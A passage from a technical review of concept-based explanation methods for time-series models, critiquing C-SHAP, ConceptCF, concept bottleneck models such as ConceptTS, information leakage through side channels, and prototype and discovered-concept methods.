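Jutte and colleagues tested C-SHAP with wavelets, a standard tool that separates a signal into coarse and fine detail, and with a decomposition of their own design:

signal = trend + level + scale × (slow changes + variance × fast changes)

Trend is the best-fitting straight line, level is the average after the trend is subtracted, and scale is the largest deviation from that average. Variance describes how the size of the fast changes varies over time.

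The first experiment used three-second recordings from a motion sensor above the right knee. Ten recurrent networks learned to classify the recordings as standing, walking, sitting or lying, with an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent. Level and scale contributed most to the predictions. This makes sense because the average reading depends on the angle of the leg, and the readings vary more during walking than during the other activities.

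In the second experiment, networks used 100 cycles of pressure readings from the compressor outlet to predict how many more cycles a simulated aircraft engine would run before failing. Their typical error was 20.9 cycles. Trend contributed most to the predictions, but it was not visible when the team instead scored individual time points for one engine.

Both findings are plausible, but the paper offers no other support for them. The team did not test whether C-SHAP could find a known concept planted in synthetic data. The summary averages absolute contributions, so a concept that raised the output in one trained network and lowered it in another would still appear important. It also pools correct and incorrect predictions, although about a quarter of the activity classifications were wrong.

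*Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jutte and Odyurt, 2026) examines the errors of a network that used the electrical current drawn by a small computer to tell normal operation from a broken fan or an unstable power supply. The network was 83.78 per cent accurate with windows of 100 readings. The local level of the current contributed most to its predictions, but contributed less where the network made mistakes. Many of these mistakes occurred at levels common to normal operation and a broken fan. The researchers reasoned that longer windows would more often include several levels, and accuracy rose to 87.9 per cent with 200 readings and 92.3 per cent with 400.

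This is a practical success for developers, although longer windows might have helped anyway, and the researchers did not compare their approach with routine tuning. It is less useful to an operator, because the summary scores refer to the true class, which an operator doesn't know when an alarm sounds. Such scores also tend to drop when the model is wrong, because contributions have to add up to the output for the true class, and that output is low when the model chooses another class.

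### Frequency bands

Components are most likely to match expert concepts in fields where experts already describe signals by frequency. *FreqRISE* (2024) masks parts of a signal's frequency spectrum, converts the result back into a signal and runs the model on it. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the signal into frequency bands with a bank of filters, then searches for a small set of bands that preserves the model's output.

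One test of FLEXtime used a model that recognises sleep stages from an EEG. For stage N2, importance peaked near 3 and 13 Hz, and the second peak matches sleep spindles, bursts at 12–14 Hz that specialists use to identify this stage. For deep sleep the peak was near 2 Hz, as expected. The alpha activity typical of wakefulness was missing, possibly because the electrodes were not at the back of the head, where it is strongest. These results are averages over correctly classified recordings, so they don't show which bands the model relied on when it was wrong.

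Brüsch and colleagues also tested faithfulness by keeping only the top-ranked 10 per cent of frequencies. The sleep model then gave the correct stage an average probability of 0.746, compared with 0.638 for FreqRISE's ranking and 0.289 for a random one. Smoothing the explanations made them easier to read but lowered the average probability to 0.724.

### Searching for a change that alters the output

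A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different for the model to give another answer, whereas Shapley values only divide up the prediction it gave. The explanation is a version of the input, modified as little as possible, that changes the model's output.

ConceptCF, which Jutte and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for counterfactuals by changing components. In their demonstration, a model classified a recording as walking. It would have classified it as sitting if the scale of the movement had been smaller and its level had shifted. The method minimises

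0.4 × O(confidence) + 0.6 × O(proximity) + 0.4 × O(sparsity) + 0.2 × O(plausibility)

on condition that the predicted class changes. The four terms are:

- **Confidence:** one minus the model's highest probability for any class other than the original.
- **Proximity:** the average change per time point, relative to the normal variation at that point.
- **Sparsity:** the share of concepts that changed.
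- **Plausibility:** how much harder the new signal is to reconstruct for an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore normal signals. (The printed formula takes a minimum with zero, which would never penalise an implausible signal. The positive scores in the results imply a maximum.)

A genetic algorithm searches for the counterfactual, starting from the most similar training recording in a different class. It creates variants by adding noise to single numbers, such as scale, or by copying whole sequences, such as the slow changes, from other recordings. It then keeps the best candidates for the next round. Because the starting recording already belongs to a different class, the search always ends with a valid counterfactual, but it may not find the smallest possible change.

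The team compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets of movement, heartbeat, coffee and artificial signals. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and methods share a rank if their results did not differ significantly in the statistical test.

| Method | What it changes | Validity | Confidence | Proximity | Sparsity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptCF | Concepts | 100% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
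| Wachter | Single points | 92.9% on one dataset, otherwise 100% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Native Guide | A stretch of signal | 100% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TSEvo | Stretches or frequencies | 100% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Glacier | An autoencoder's internal values | 100% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Sub-SpaCE | Several stretches | 100% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With five datasets, the test can distinguish two methods only if one does worse on all five. ConceptCF and Wachter therefore share first place for proximity, even though Wachter's counterfactuals were two to six times closer to the original on four of the datasets. Glacier had an advantage on plausibility because it works inside the same kind of autoencoder that produces the plausibility score.

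The sparsity ranking is hard to interpret because the team counted changed concepts for ConceptCF, stretches of signal for Native Guide and Sub-SpaCE, and single points for the rest. Raising the level of a recording scores 0.17 when counted in concepts, since one of six changes, but 1.00 when counted in points, since they all change. The team also writes that ConceptCF was the sparsest on every dataset, but in the results TSEvo had a lower, and therefore sparser, score on two (0.237 against 0.262, and 0.312 against 0.330).

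Anyone with access to the model can easily confirm a counterfactual by running the model on the modified signal. But other changes might also alter the output, so a counterfactual that changes only scale does not show that the model ignores trend.

### Signals unlike anything in training

Both methods run the model on artificial signals. Suppose C-SHAP keeps the level from a recording of someone lying down and takes all other components from a recording of someone walking. The model then receives a signal with the leg angle of a person lying down and the swing of a person walking. Training did not prepare the model for such a signal, so its output may not be meaningful, but C-SHAP still uses that output to calculate the contributions. ConceptCF's plausibility term discourages such combinations but does not rule them out.

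Frye and colleagues measured how much this can distort explanations, using synthetic data with 20 features rather than time series. Outliers differed from normal cases because their first five features broke a correlation with the rest. The model detected outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should have ranked those five features highest. With ordinary replacement values, a quarter of the explanations did not at low noise, and two-thirds did not at the highest noise level. C-SHAP replaces fewer and larger pieces, so these error rates may not apply to it.

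To remedy this, Frye and colleagues recommend choosing replacements that fit the components still in place. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the explanations then depend too much on the data. Suppose engines with a steep pressure trend also have an unusual average pressure, or level. If we keep such an engine's level and replace its trend, the new trend will be steep too, so level receives credit even if the model ignores it. This misleads anyone who wants to know what the model used. Taufiq and colleagues propose keeping the original kind of replacement but restricting it to realistic inputs.

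Another option is to train the model to work with missing inputs. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) does this for electricity demand, but training takes much longer and the error is about 1 per cent higher. On synthetic data, its importance scores were close to the true values except for the month, while two methods that sample replacement values were less accurate. Its explanations cover groups of inputs, such as past demand or temperature, but not trend or scale. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained forecasters that already accept incomplete inputs.

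Removing a component is no safer than replacing it. Jutte and Odyurt avoided setting components to zero because a current with no fast fluctuations would be unrealistic. Setting frequencies to zero can also add patterns. When Brüsch and colleagues isolated one narrow band of a spoken word by zeroing the other frequencies, ripples appeared across roughly the first third of the recording. Their own filters avoided the ripples but still removed whole bands.

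### Compared with what?

Even with realistic signals, a concept's contribution depends on the background, which is the set of values that replace the concept when it is masked. Suppose a model's risk score is 0.01 times the average heart rate, and a patient's average is 90 beats per minute. The patient's level contributes +0.30 to the score if the background is healthy adults with an average of 60, but −0.10 if it is intensive care patients with an average of 100. Both results are correct, but a clinician can't interpret either one without knowing the comparison group.

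Studies of how much the background matters have used methods that score segments or points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared a background of zeros with the training average and usually found little difference in the quality of explanations, with clear exceptions for some combinations of model and dataset. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports that changing the background had the most effect on explanations from KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, and much less on those from methods that group points. C-SHAP also groups points, which may make it less sensitive to the background, but its developers did not test other backgrounds.

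### When a component is not what the expert means

A component may not measure what its name suggests. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 for 50 readings, then drops suddenly to 100 for the next 50. The best-fitting straight line falls by about 30 over the record. C-SHAP would treat this line as the trend and divide the remainder among the other components. A clinician would see one abrupt drop, but the explanation might show a downward trend, a large scale and some slow changes.

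The electricity price study has a similar problem. It used a cycle of one hour for its seasonal component, so the daily rise and fall in prices would end up mostly in the "trend". Many clinical concepts don't correspond to any component. For example, a prolonged QT interval can't be expressed as a combination of trend, level and scale, because measuring the interval requires finding where particular waves begin and end.

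Changing the decomposition can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. For one movement recording, the custom decomposition gave scale the largest contribution. With wavelets, the coarse component contributed most and the finest detail contributed little, probably because wavelets divide the size of the swings among several components. Jutte and colleagues chose settings such as window lengths by eye and did not test how much other settings would change the results.

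Models trained on components depend even more on the choice of decomposition. In *Comparison of Electrocardiogram between Dilated Cardiomyopathy and Ischemic Cardiomyopathy*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2024) used two decompositions to distinguish two heart muscle diseases in 87 patients. The best accuracy was 92.54 per cent with one and 98.30 per cent with the other. The first component was the most informative under one method, and the second and third were under the other. A finding that a particular component matters most therefore reflects the decomposition as much as the disease.

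Jutte and colleagues designed their components to be easier to understand than wavelets, and they argue in the ConceptCF paper that this makes the explanations inherently interpretable. They have not tested this with users and leave it to future work in both papers, so it is still unknown whether an engineer or clinician would interpret "scale" or "slow changes" as intended, or could use them to catch a wrong prediction.

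## Models that predict through named concepts

The developer of a concept bottleneck model chooses concepts from the expert's vocabulary before training, whereas some other methods calculate components such as trend and scale from the signal. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the now standard form of this design for images. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

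### Two stages and an assumption

In the first stage, an encoder estimates the concepts c from the signal x. In the second, a predictor computes the output y from c. De Felice and colleagues write this as:

P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) P(c | x)

For any model, the chain rule of probability gives P(y, c | x) = P(y | c, x) P(c | x). The bottleneck drops x from the first factor, which assumes that the signal x holds no further information about the output y once the concepts c are known. If the model works this way, its concept values are the complete basis for its prediction.

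Suppose a monitor has one concept, "irregular rhythm", and estimates from a trace that the rhythm is irregular with probability 0.9. Its predictor gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.7 if the rhythm is irregular and 0.05 if it is regular. The output is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635. A clinician who sees that the rhythm is regular can set the concept to 0, and the output drops to 0.05.

An intervention means changing a concept by hand and recomputing the output. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy improved significantly when they corrected their models' mistakes about concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two further uses. A radiologist can enter "bone spurs" as a hint before the model has processed the image. A developer can use interventions as a test, because a model that uses its concepts properly should become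 more accurate as it receives more correct values.

Developers can train the two stages separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises a single loss:

L = L(output) + λ L(concepts)

A larger λ makes training enforce the experts' concepts more strongly, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee model and λ = 0.01 for a model that identified birds. When λ is small, distorting a concept's value adds little to the training loss, so the encoder can distort it if that improves the output.

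### How information gets past the concepts

Many bottleneck models pass the value 0.9 itself to the predictor instead of adding up the yes and no cases as in the example above. This allows leakage, in which the output depends on information beyond the stated meaning of the concepts.

Suppose the encoder gives "irregular rhythm" a value of 0.97 when the trace also shows a wide QRS complex, and 0.88 when it doesn't. Both values count as yes, so the concept still appears perfectly accurate. But if patients with a wide complex are ill more often, the predictor can learn to treat 0.97 as a sign of illness. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that users can no longer interpret the value as the probability that the concept is present. A clinician who raises 0.88 to 1 to confirm the irregular rhythm would also unknowingly indicate to the predictor that the complex is wide.

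Espinosa Zarlenga defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is a concept's true label, Ĉ the model's value for it and Y the outcome, then the value leaks information about the outcome when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A concept's value can also leak information about a different concept, as with the QRS complex. Some models have a side channel, a connection that carries unnamed information from the signal to the predictor.

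Researchers have proposed several ways to detect leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80 per cent and the model reaches 86 per cent, the extra six points must come from other information. But a model that scores 78 per cent could still leak, because it may use the true concepts badly and make up for this with hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, beginning with the concepts least related to the outcome. If the predicted concepts work better, they contain information that the true concepts do not.

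### Clinical summaries

In *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) built an early concept bottleneck model for time series. Their model predicted which intensive care patients would need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It used six hours of 28 vital signs and laboratory values from each of 15,552 patients, about 10 per cent of whom received the drugs.

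Wu and colleagues' model first condensed each measurement into summaries such as its average, its slope and the share of time it spent below a threshold. It learned the thresholds and the number of hours to look back during training. Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, had predicted deaths in hospital from summaries such as "falling mean arterial pressure", but accurate predictions required a long list of them. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries into four concepts, with at most 40 summaries in total, and used logistic regression to calculate the risk from the concepts.

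Nobody labelled these concepts in advance. An intensive care specialist who reviewed the groups afterwards recognised kidney function in one that contained urine output, blood pressure and blood urea nitrogen. Another group resembled signs of sepsis. But a second model with similar accuracy had learned partly different groups, and the specialist saw no obvious reason why one of them combined a blood clotting measure with breathing rate. A clinician can delete a term that doesn't belong, but can't correct the value of a concept such as "kidney function", because without labels it has no correct value.

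Wu and colleagues report that their model performed about as well as less interpretable ones. But the version that most clearly outperformed a standard recurrent network lacked the penalties that keep the groups small and distinct. They did not use that version to interpret concepts, because its groups might not have been meaningful.

### A forecaster with assigned components

van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, adapted the idea to forecasting. They took Autoformer, a transformer for long forecasts, and divided one of its layers into three components. They trained one component to resemble the forecast of a simple autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Another had to resemble the hour of the day, and the third was free to learn anything useful.

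To measure resemblance, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whether two representations treat the same examples as similar. A CKA of 0 means no similarity, and 1 means the representations are identical apart from scale and rotation. The training loss was:

L = 0.7 × forecast error + 0.3 × (1 − average CKA of the two assigned components)

The team also removed the connection that normally carries information around this part of the network, because it would have let the model bypass all three components.

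On electricity data, the component for the hour reached a CKA of 0.99 when the bottleneck was in the attention block and 0.77 when it was in the feed-forward block. The component for the autoregressive model reached only 0.58 and 0.61, so its label describes it loosely. The free component is a side channel that seemed to pick up rapid fluctuations.

Adding the feed-forward bottleneck lowered the squared error on two of six datasets and raised it by 1 to 12 per cent on the other four. The simple autoregressive model beat every transformer on four of the six. On weather data, its squared error was 0.006, compared with about 0.27 for the transformers. This gap is so large that the models may not have been forecasting equally far ahead. If the comparison is fair, a user who wants an interpretable forecast could use the autoregressive model instead of a transformer on the four datasets where it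 had the lower error.

In their intervention, van Sprang and colleagues gave the electricity model timestamps up to 23 hours late, then replaced the hour component's activity with its activity under the correct timestamps. In the feed-forward version, this improved the forecast at every delay and nearly restored the original accuracy. In the attention version, it made the forecast worse for short delays. That version's hour component had matched the hour almost perfectly, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that an intervention will work.

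The experiment is better evidence about where the model represents the time than about how to correct its errors in practice, because an operator who knows the correct timestamps can enter them as input. *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2025) extended the approach to two more transformers and to synthetic data.

### Rules about time as concepts

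*Guided by Stars* uses formulas in Signal Temporal Logic as its concepts. One example describes the temperature τ of a room:

F[0,10] (τ ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] τ ≥ 22)

F means "at some point", G means "throughout", ∧ means "and", and the numbers in brackets are times in minutes. The formula means that at some moment in the next ten minutes the room is at 25 degrees or warmer, and for an hour from that moment it never drops below 22.

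Each formula also produces a score for how far a signal is from violating or satisfying it. Suppose the room peaks at 26 degrees after eight minutes, and its lowest temperature in the following hour is 22.5 degrees. The peak is 1 degree above the first threshold and the lowest temperature is 0.5 above the second, so the score is the smaller margin, 0.5. If the lowest temperature had been 21 degrees, the score would be −1 and the formula would be false.

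STELLE generates formulas at random from a grammar and keeps those that behave differently from one another. A neural network then classifies a signal from how well it matches the formulas and how unusual those match scores are for the other classes. For one movement recording, the explanation was that the second channel reaches at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. Anyone can check whether a formula like this is true of a signal, but no expert chose the formulas, and they may not correspond to anything an expert would look for.

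The formula the user sees may also differ from the one the network used. After making a prediction, STELLE adjusts the thresholds of the most relevant formulas, negates some of them and simplifies the result, so that the explanation separates the classes better and is easier to read. A user who confirms the displayed formula has therefore not confirmed exactly what the network based its prediction on.

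STELLE's average accuracy on ten datasets was 0.64, lower than that of most methods in the comparison. On a dataset of basic movements, its explanations averaged about 9 symbols when the model was right and 19 when it was wrong, so a long formula might be a sign that the prediction is wrong. But the lengths varied widely (the standard deviation was about 11 in both groups), and on epilepsy data the averages were almost equal, at 9.2 and 9.7.

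### ConceptTS: a language model writes the labelling rules

The main difficulty with concept bottlenecks is labelling, because someone has to mark every concept in every training example. *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a large language model to do this. The system uses 96 hours of hourly measurements to forecast Beijing's PM2.5, the concentration of airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, over the next 96 hours.

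1. Software summarises the training data with statistics such as the average, slope and range of each measurement, and groups similar periods together.
2. The language model receives these summaries in a single prompt. It proposes concepts, each with a name, a description and a short Python rule. For "cold", the rule might check whether the average temperature is below a threshold that the language model has chosen.
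3. The rules label all the training data. The developers discard any concept that is almost always or almost never present.
4. The forecaster learns to predict the labels and the PM2.5 values jointly. It doesn't need the language model after that.

The concepts belong to three bottlenecks. In the main experiments, the first has 20 concepts about the past 96 hours, such as whether it was mostly rainy. The second has 50 concepts for each four-hour block of the forecast period, such as whether the wind is calm. The third has 20 concepts about the forecast period as a whole, such as a large swing in air pressure. Rules about the future may not refer to PM2.5, because that would reveal the value being predicted.

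For each concept, the model estimates a probability p and passes on a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent":

p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻

The two lists are the same for every input, so of the three, only p can carry information about a particular case. A small residual channel also takes unnamed information from the encoder straight to the predictor, to supply details the concepts don't capture, such as exact magnitudes. During training, a penalty on the size of this channel's values discourages the model from relying on it.

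Anyone can easily check whether a concept is present by running the rules on the data. Checking a whole forecast is harder because it has 1,240 concept values (50 for each of 24 blocks, plus the other 40). This makes the bottleneck wider than the model's information about the forecast period, which consists of 960 numbers (ten measurements for each of 96 hours).

The rules also work poorly for trends. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the model recognised each concept and found AUROCs above 0.9 for most concepts about levels, such as "cold" or "dry", but below 0.7 for the worst-recognised concepts about rises, falls and stability. They blame the summary statistics, which do not describe the shape of a curve. For short blocks, they prompt the language model to define "rising" by comparing the average of the second half with that of the first. Readings of 10, 14, 8 and 18 zigzag, but their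 two halves average 12 and 13, so such a rule could label them as rising.

### Accuracy with the future known

At the monitoring site used for most of the tests, ConceptTS forecast PM2.5 with an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 12.34 for the best competing method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. ConceptTS achieved this only when it was given the actual weather and the actual levels of five other pollutants for the 96 hours it was forecasting. One of those pollutants was PM10, which includes PM2.5 because it covers all particles smaller than 10 micrometres.

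An operator has weather forecasts but not next week's pollution readings. Without any information about the future, the model's error rose from 12.71 to 55.59. The comparison with competing methods is fair, since they received the same inputs and did about as badly, with errors between 54.78 and 59.16. The 12.71 figure indicates how well the model can infer PM2.5 from conditions at the time, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can forecast.

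The team also measured how much each bottleneck mattered by fixing its concepts at their average values. The full model's error was 15.04. It rose to 58.24 with the concepts for four-hour blocks fixed and to 16.45 with those for the whole forecast period fixed, but only to 15.08 with those for the past fixed. This last result matters for how users interpret explanations that cite the past. In a case study, Jiang and colleagues highlight one such concept, that PM2.5 had tended to fall when the wind rose. The concept was strongly active and correctly described the data, but on average the forecasts would have been almost as accurate with all the concepts about the past fixed.

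ConceptTS did worse on electricity demand in a Chinese province. Its error was 0.350 on a standardised scale, against 0.153 for the best competitor. Every other method beat it, even though all of them had access to the future conditions. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to a change between the training and test data, but mainly to the lack of concepts for daily and yearly cycles.

### What the residual channel carries

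ConceptTS allows an unusually direct measurement of leakage through a side channel. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with three different penalty strengths on this residual channel, then compared the full model's error with its error using only the concepts.

| Penalty weight | Error, full model | Error, concepts only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 | 161.0% |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 | 38.3% |
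| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 | 0.5% |

With the weak penalty, a user who saw only the concepts would miss much of what determined the forecast. With the strong penalty, the concepts accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy, but its error was 21 per cent higher.

With the weak penalty, the predictor learned to rely on the channel and did badly without it. The error of 33.07 therefore measures that reliance, not how much information the concepts can hold, since the same concepts supported an error of 15.43 under the strong penalty.

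ConceptTS's headline error of 12.71 comes from the version with the weakest penalty and therefore the most leakage. Jiang and colleagues switched the channel off for their case studies and intervention test, and the error was then about 15.4. No single version in the paper was nearly as accurate as XGBoost while also using concepts that accounted for almost the whole forecast, though ConceptTS achieved each separately.

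They also found a bypass in ProtoTS, a prototype-based forecaster. On their data, its similarity scores hardly changed between inputs, while a separate path from the encoder carried most of the information.

### When correct labels make the forecast worse

Even with the side channel closed, the forecast might not depend on the concept values. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing every concept value in the test set and measuring the error again.

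| Concept values | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 15.37 | |
| True labels (0 or 1) | 23.33 | +7.96 |
| Random labels | 60.82 | +45.45 |
| Inverted labels | 99.66 | +84.29 |

The large error with inverted labels confirms that the predictor relies on the concept values, but not that these values mean what their names suggest, because inverting them would also destroy any information hidden in them.

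Replacing all the model's concept values with the true labels raised the forecast error by 52 per cent, whereas an expert who corrects a concept expects a better forecast. By Espinosa Zarlenga's test, the model does not use its concepts as intended.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's values express degrees, such as "slightly cold" and "very cold", which a label of 0 or 1 cannot. Suppose the rule for "cold" is an average below 5 degrees, and the model gives a value of 0.6 at 4 degrees and 0.99 at −8. On a 4-degree day, an operator correctly applies the rule and changes the value from 0.6 to 1. This makes the forecast worse, because the predictor now receives a value close to the one for −8 degrees and forecasts the pollution of a much colder day.

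This explanation is plausible and fairly reassuring, because the value for "cold" would still measure only how cold it is. But the result would look the same if that value also contained information about PM10 or the time of day. A developer could check this by comparing periods with the same temperature to see whether the value still varies with PM10. Alternatively, the predictor may be unable to handle hundreds of values that are all exactly 0 or 1, because it rarely saw such inputs in training.

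The test also replaced every value at once, including the many that were already on the correct side of 0.5, whereas an expert would change one or two that looked wrong. Raising a value from 0.1 to 1 when the concept is clearly present might well improve the forecast. Jiang and colleagues did not test such single corrections, but they did vary one concept, "calm", from 0 to 1 in two cases. The PM2.5 forecast rose on both a clean day and a heavily polluted one, as it should, because still air traps pollution. Users may therefore be able to trust the direction of a change more than its size.

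### Possible remedies

One remedy is to train the predictor on the true labels instead of the encoder's values. It would then never learn to treat 0.6 and 0.99 differently, and a correction to 1 would mean the same thing as in training. But this lowers accuracy if the concepts are incomplete. In tests on bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga found that models trained this way lost more accuracy than others when concepts were missing.

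Finer concepts would address the cause Jiang and colleagues suggest. If the model had separate concepts for "slightly cold" and "very cold", or one concept measured in degrees, an operator could make a correction as precise as the model's own estimate. The knee model already used graded findings instead of yes-or-no ones. For ConceptTS, the language model could write rules for several levels, although this would add to the 1,240 values.

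A developer can also penalise surplus information in the concept values during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose steadily as simulated users corrected more groups of concepts, a pattern that ConceptTS does not show. The penalty may not always be necessary. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared several designs and found that, on one set of animal photographs, all of them retained little irrelevant information and correcting concepts worked almost equally well in each. Both papers tested images, so their results may not carry over to forecasts.

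Espinosa Zarlenga objects to removing all leakage. A strict bottleneck can be accurate only if the concepts include everything relevant to the outcome, and real sets of concepts rarely do. For example, a model recognising reptiles without the concept "scales" must either use unnamed information or make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing some leakage but training the model to perform well when it receives the correct value for every concept. ConceptTS was not trained this way, so adding such training might be the most direct way to make corrections helpful while keeping the accuracy that the residual channel provides.

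Critics reply that users of a leaky model cannot reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that this is true of any model with incomplete concepts, leaky or not. That answer is less convincing when users need to verify a prediction, because they can confirm every concept in a leaky model and still not know why it raised the alarm. A strict model with incomplete concepts may be wrong more often, but its users can see everything the prediction depends on.

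For a system like ConceptTS, operators can sometimes avoid the problem by correcting the measurement instead of the concept. If the model treats tomorrow as calm because the wind forecast was wrong, the operator can enter the right wind speed, and the encoder will then recalculate "calm" on the scale the predictor learned. This does not help when the measurement is right but the encoder calculates the wrong concept value from it.

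## Concepts discovered from data and named afterwards

A concept bottleneck can show only the concepts that its developers, or a language model they used, listed before training. If the model has learned to rely on something unexpected, such as electrical noise from one make of recorder, the list probably omits it. Discovery methods first search the signals, or the model's internal numbers, for recurring patterns, and a person or a language model then names them. This avoids labelling examples in advance, but the name is a guess about what the pattern means.

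### Clustering a network's activations

Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, look for concepts in convolutional classifiers, networks that slide small filters along a signal. Their method has five steps:

1. Run recordings through the trained network and record the activations of several layers.
2. Stretch each layer's activations to the length of the signal, so that every time step has its own list of numbers from all the layers.
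3. Group these lists with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. Each cluster is a concept.
4. Mark on the original signal which time steps belong to each cluster.
5. Score each concept's importance by how strongly the readings at its time steps affect the distance between the model's class scores.

Suppose raising the reading at each of concept A's three time steps would change that distance at rates of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 0.4. If the sum for concept B is −0.2, dividing both sums by the larger one gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of −0.5. The method averages such sums over many recordings and calculates them separately for each channel.

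Holzapfel and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the concept makes the model less sure, but that doesn't always follow. If the model recognises a class by a dip in the signal, raising the readings fills in the dip and brings the class scores closer together. The dip then gets a negative score even though it is the model's main evidence.

An older method, MultiVISION, clusters the pieces of signal that highly active neurons respond to. In deep networks these pieces can be very long. Holzapfel and colleagues calculate that a neuron in one common design with ten blocks covers 343 time steps, so for shorter signals the method would cluster whole recordings instead of parts of them. ECLAD-ts avoids this by clustering single time steps.

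To test the method, the team planted known patterns in synthetic signals and checked whether the concepts matched them in position and importance. This test can't be exact, because a model can tell four classes apart by detecting three patterns and treating everything else as the fourth class. A planted pattern with low importance may therefore be one the model doesn't use. The planted patterns were also all local, so the synthetic tests don't show whether ECLAD-ts would find a slow trend. Because every time step belongs to exactly one cluster, the method can't mark a stretch of heart trace as both "fast" and "irregular" unless that combination has its own cluster.

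### Prototypes that the forecast may bypass

A prototype model learns a small set of typical examples during training and compares each new input with them. ProtoTS (2026) applies this idea to forecasting, with coarse prototypes for general patterns and finer ones for local variation. In outline, a prototype forecaster works in three steps:

1. An encoder condenses the recent measurements and other inputs into internal numbers.
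2. The model scores how similar these are to each prototype.
3. It mixes the prototypes' typical courses in proportion to the scores.

A model of electricity demand might have two prototypes, a working day that peaks at 900 megawatts and a holiday that peaks at 600. If tomorrow scores 0.8 for the working day and 0.2 for the holiday, the forecast peak is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 600 = 840 megawatts. An operator who knows that tomorrow is a public holiday can see that the scores are wrong.

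This only works if the scores determine the forecast. If both scores were 0.5 every day, the mixture would always peak at 750, and any difference between two days' forecasts would come from another part of the model. In the bypass that Jiang and colleagues found in ProtoTS, the scores were nearly uniform. An operator would still have seen a plausible typical day next to each forecast, but it would have explained almost nothing about that forecast.

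The finding comes from a competitor's test, so ProtoTS may behave better on other data. Its users can check this fairly easily by measuring how much the scores vary from day to day and how much the error grows when the side path is turned off.

### Segments defined by what a forecaster did not expect

Prototypes based on shape also fail to account for what came before a pattern. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* gives the example of a flat stretch of signal, which is normal after a quiet period but may be alarming after a spike. A method that compares shapes puts both stretches in the same group because they look identical.

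The paper's system, ConceptTime, compares each stretch with what a forecaster expected at that point. It has six steps:

1. Train a forecaster on unlabelled signals to predict the next measurement as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then freeze it.
2. Calculate the "predictive surprise" at every time step.
3. Cut the signal into a fixed number of segments, each 8 to 40 measurements long, at the points where total surprise is greatest.
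4. Summarise each segment with statistics from the forecaster: the average prediction and variance for each channel, the segment's length, the shape of the errors, and when and how strongly surprise rose.
5. Cluster the summaries into 8, 16 or 32 concepts.
6. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the sequence of concepts. Only this step uses labels.

For one channel, the surprise at a measurement x is:

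s = ½ [log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

If the forecaster predicts a heart rate of 80 with a standard deviation σ of 2, and the actual value is 90, the surprise is ½ (1.4 + 25) = 13.2. With a σ of 10, it is ½ (4.6 + 1) = 2.8. The same error counts for much more after a confident forecast. Because the surprise depends on σ, training includes a penalty that keeps the predicted variance in line with the actual errors.

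ConceptTime forms its concepts without labels, so, as its developers point out, its concept extractor can't learn to hide information about the label in them. Other leakage is still possible, because the classifier receives a degree of membership in every concept, and small differences between these values can carry extra information, as in other bottlenecks.

The table compares ConceptTime's accuracy with that of the best competing methods when all the training labels were available.

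| Task | ConceptTime | Best other interpretable method | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six movements, from a phone's sensors | 88.9% | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| Seizure or no seizure, from an EEG | 98.4% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
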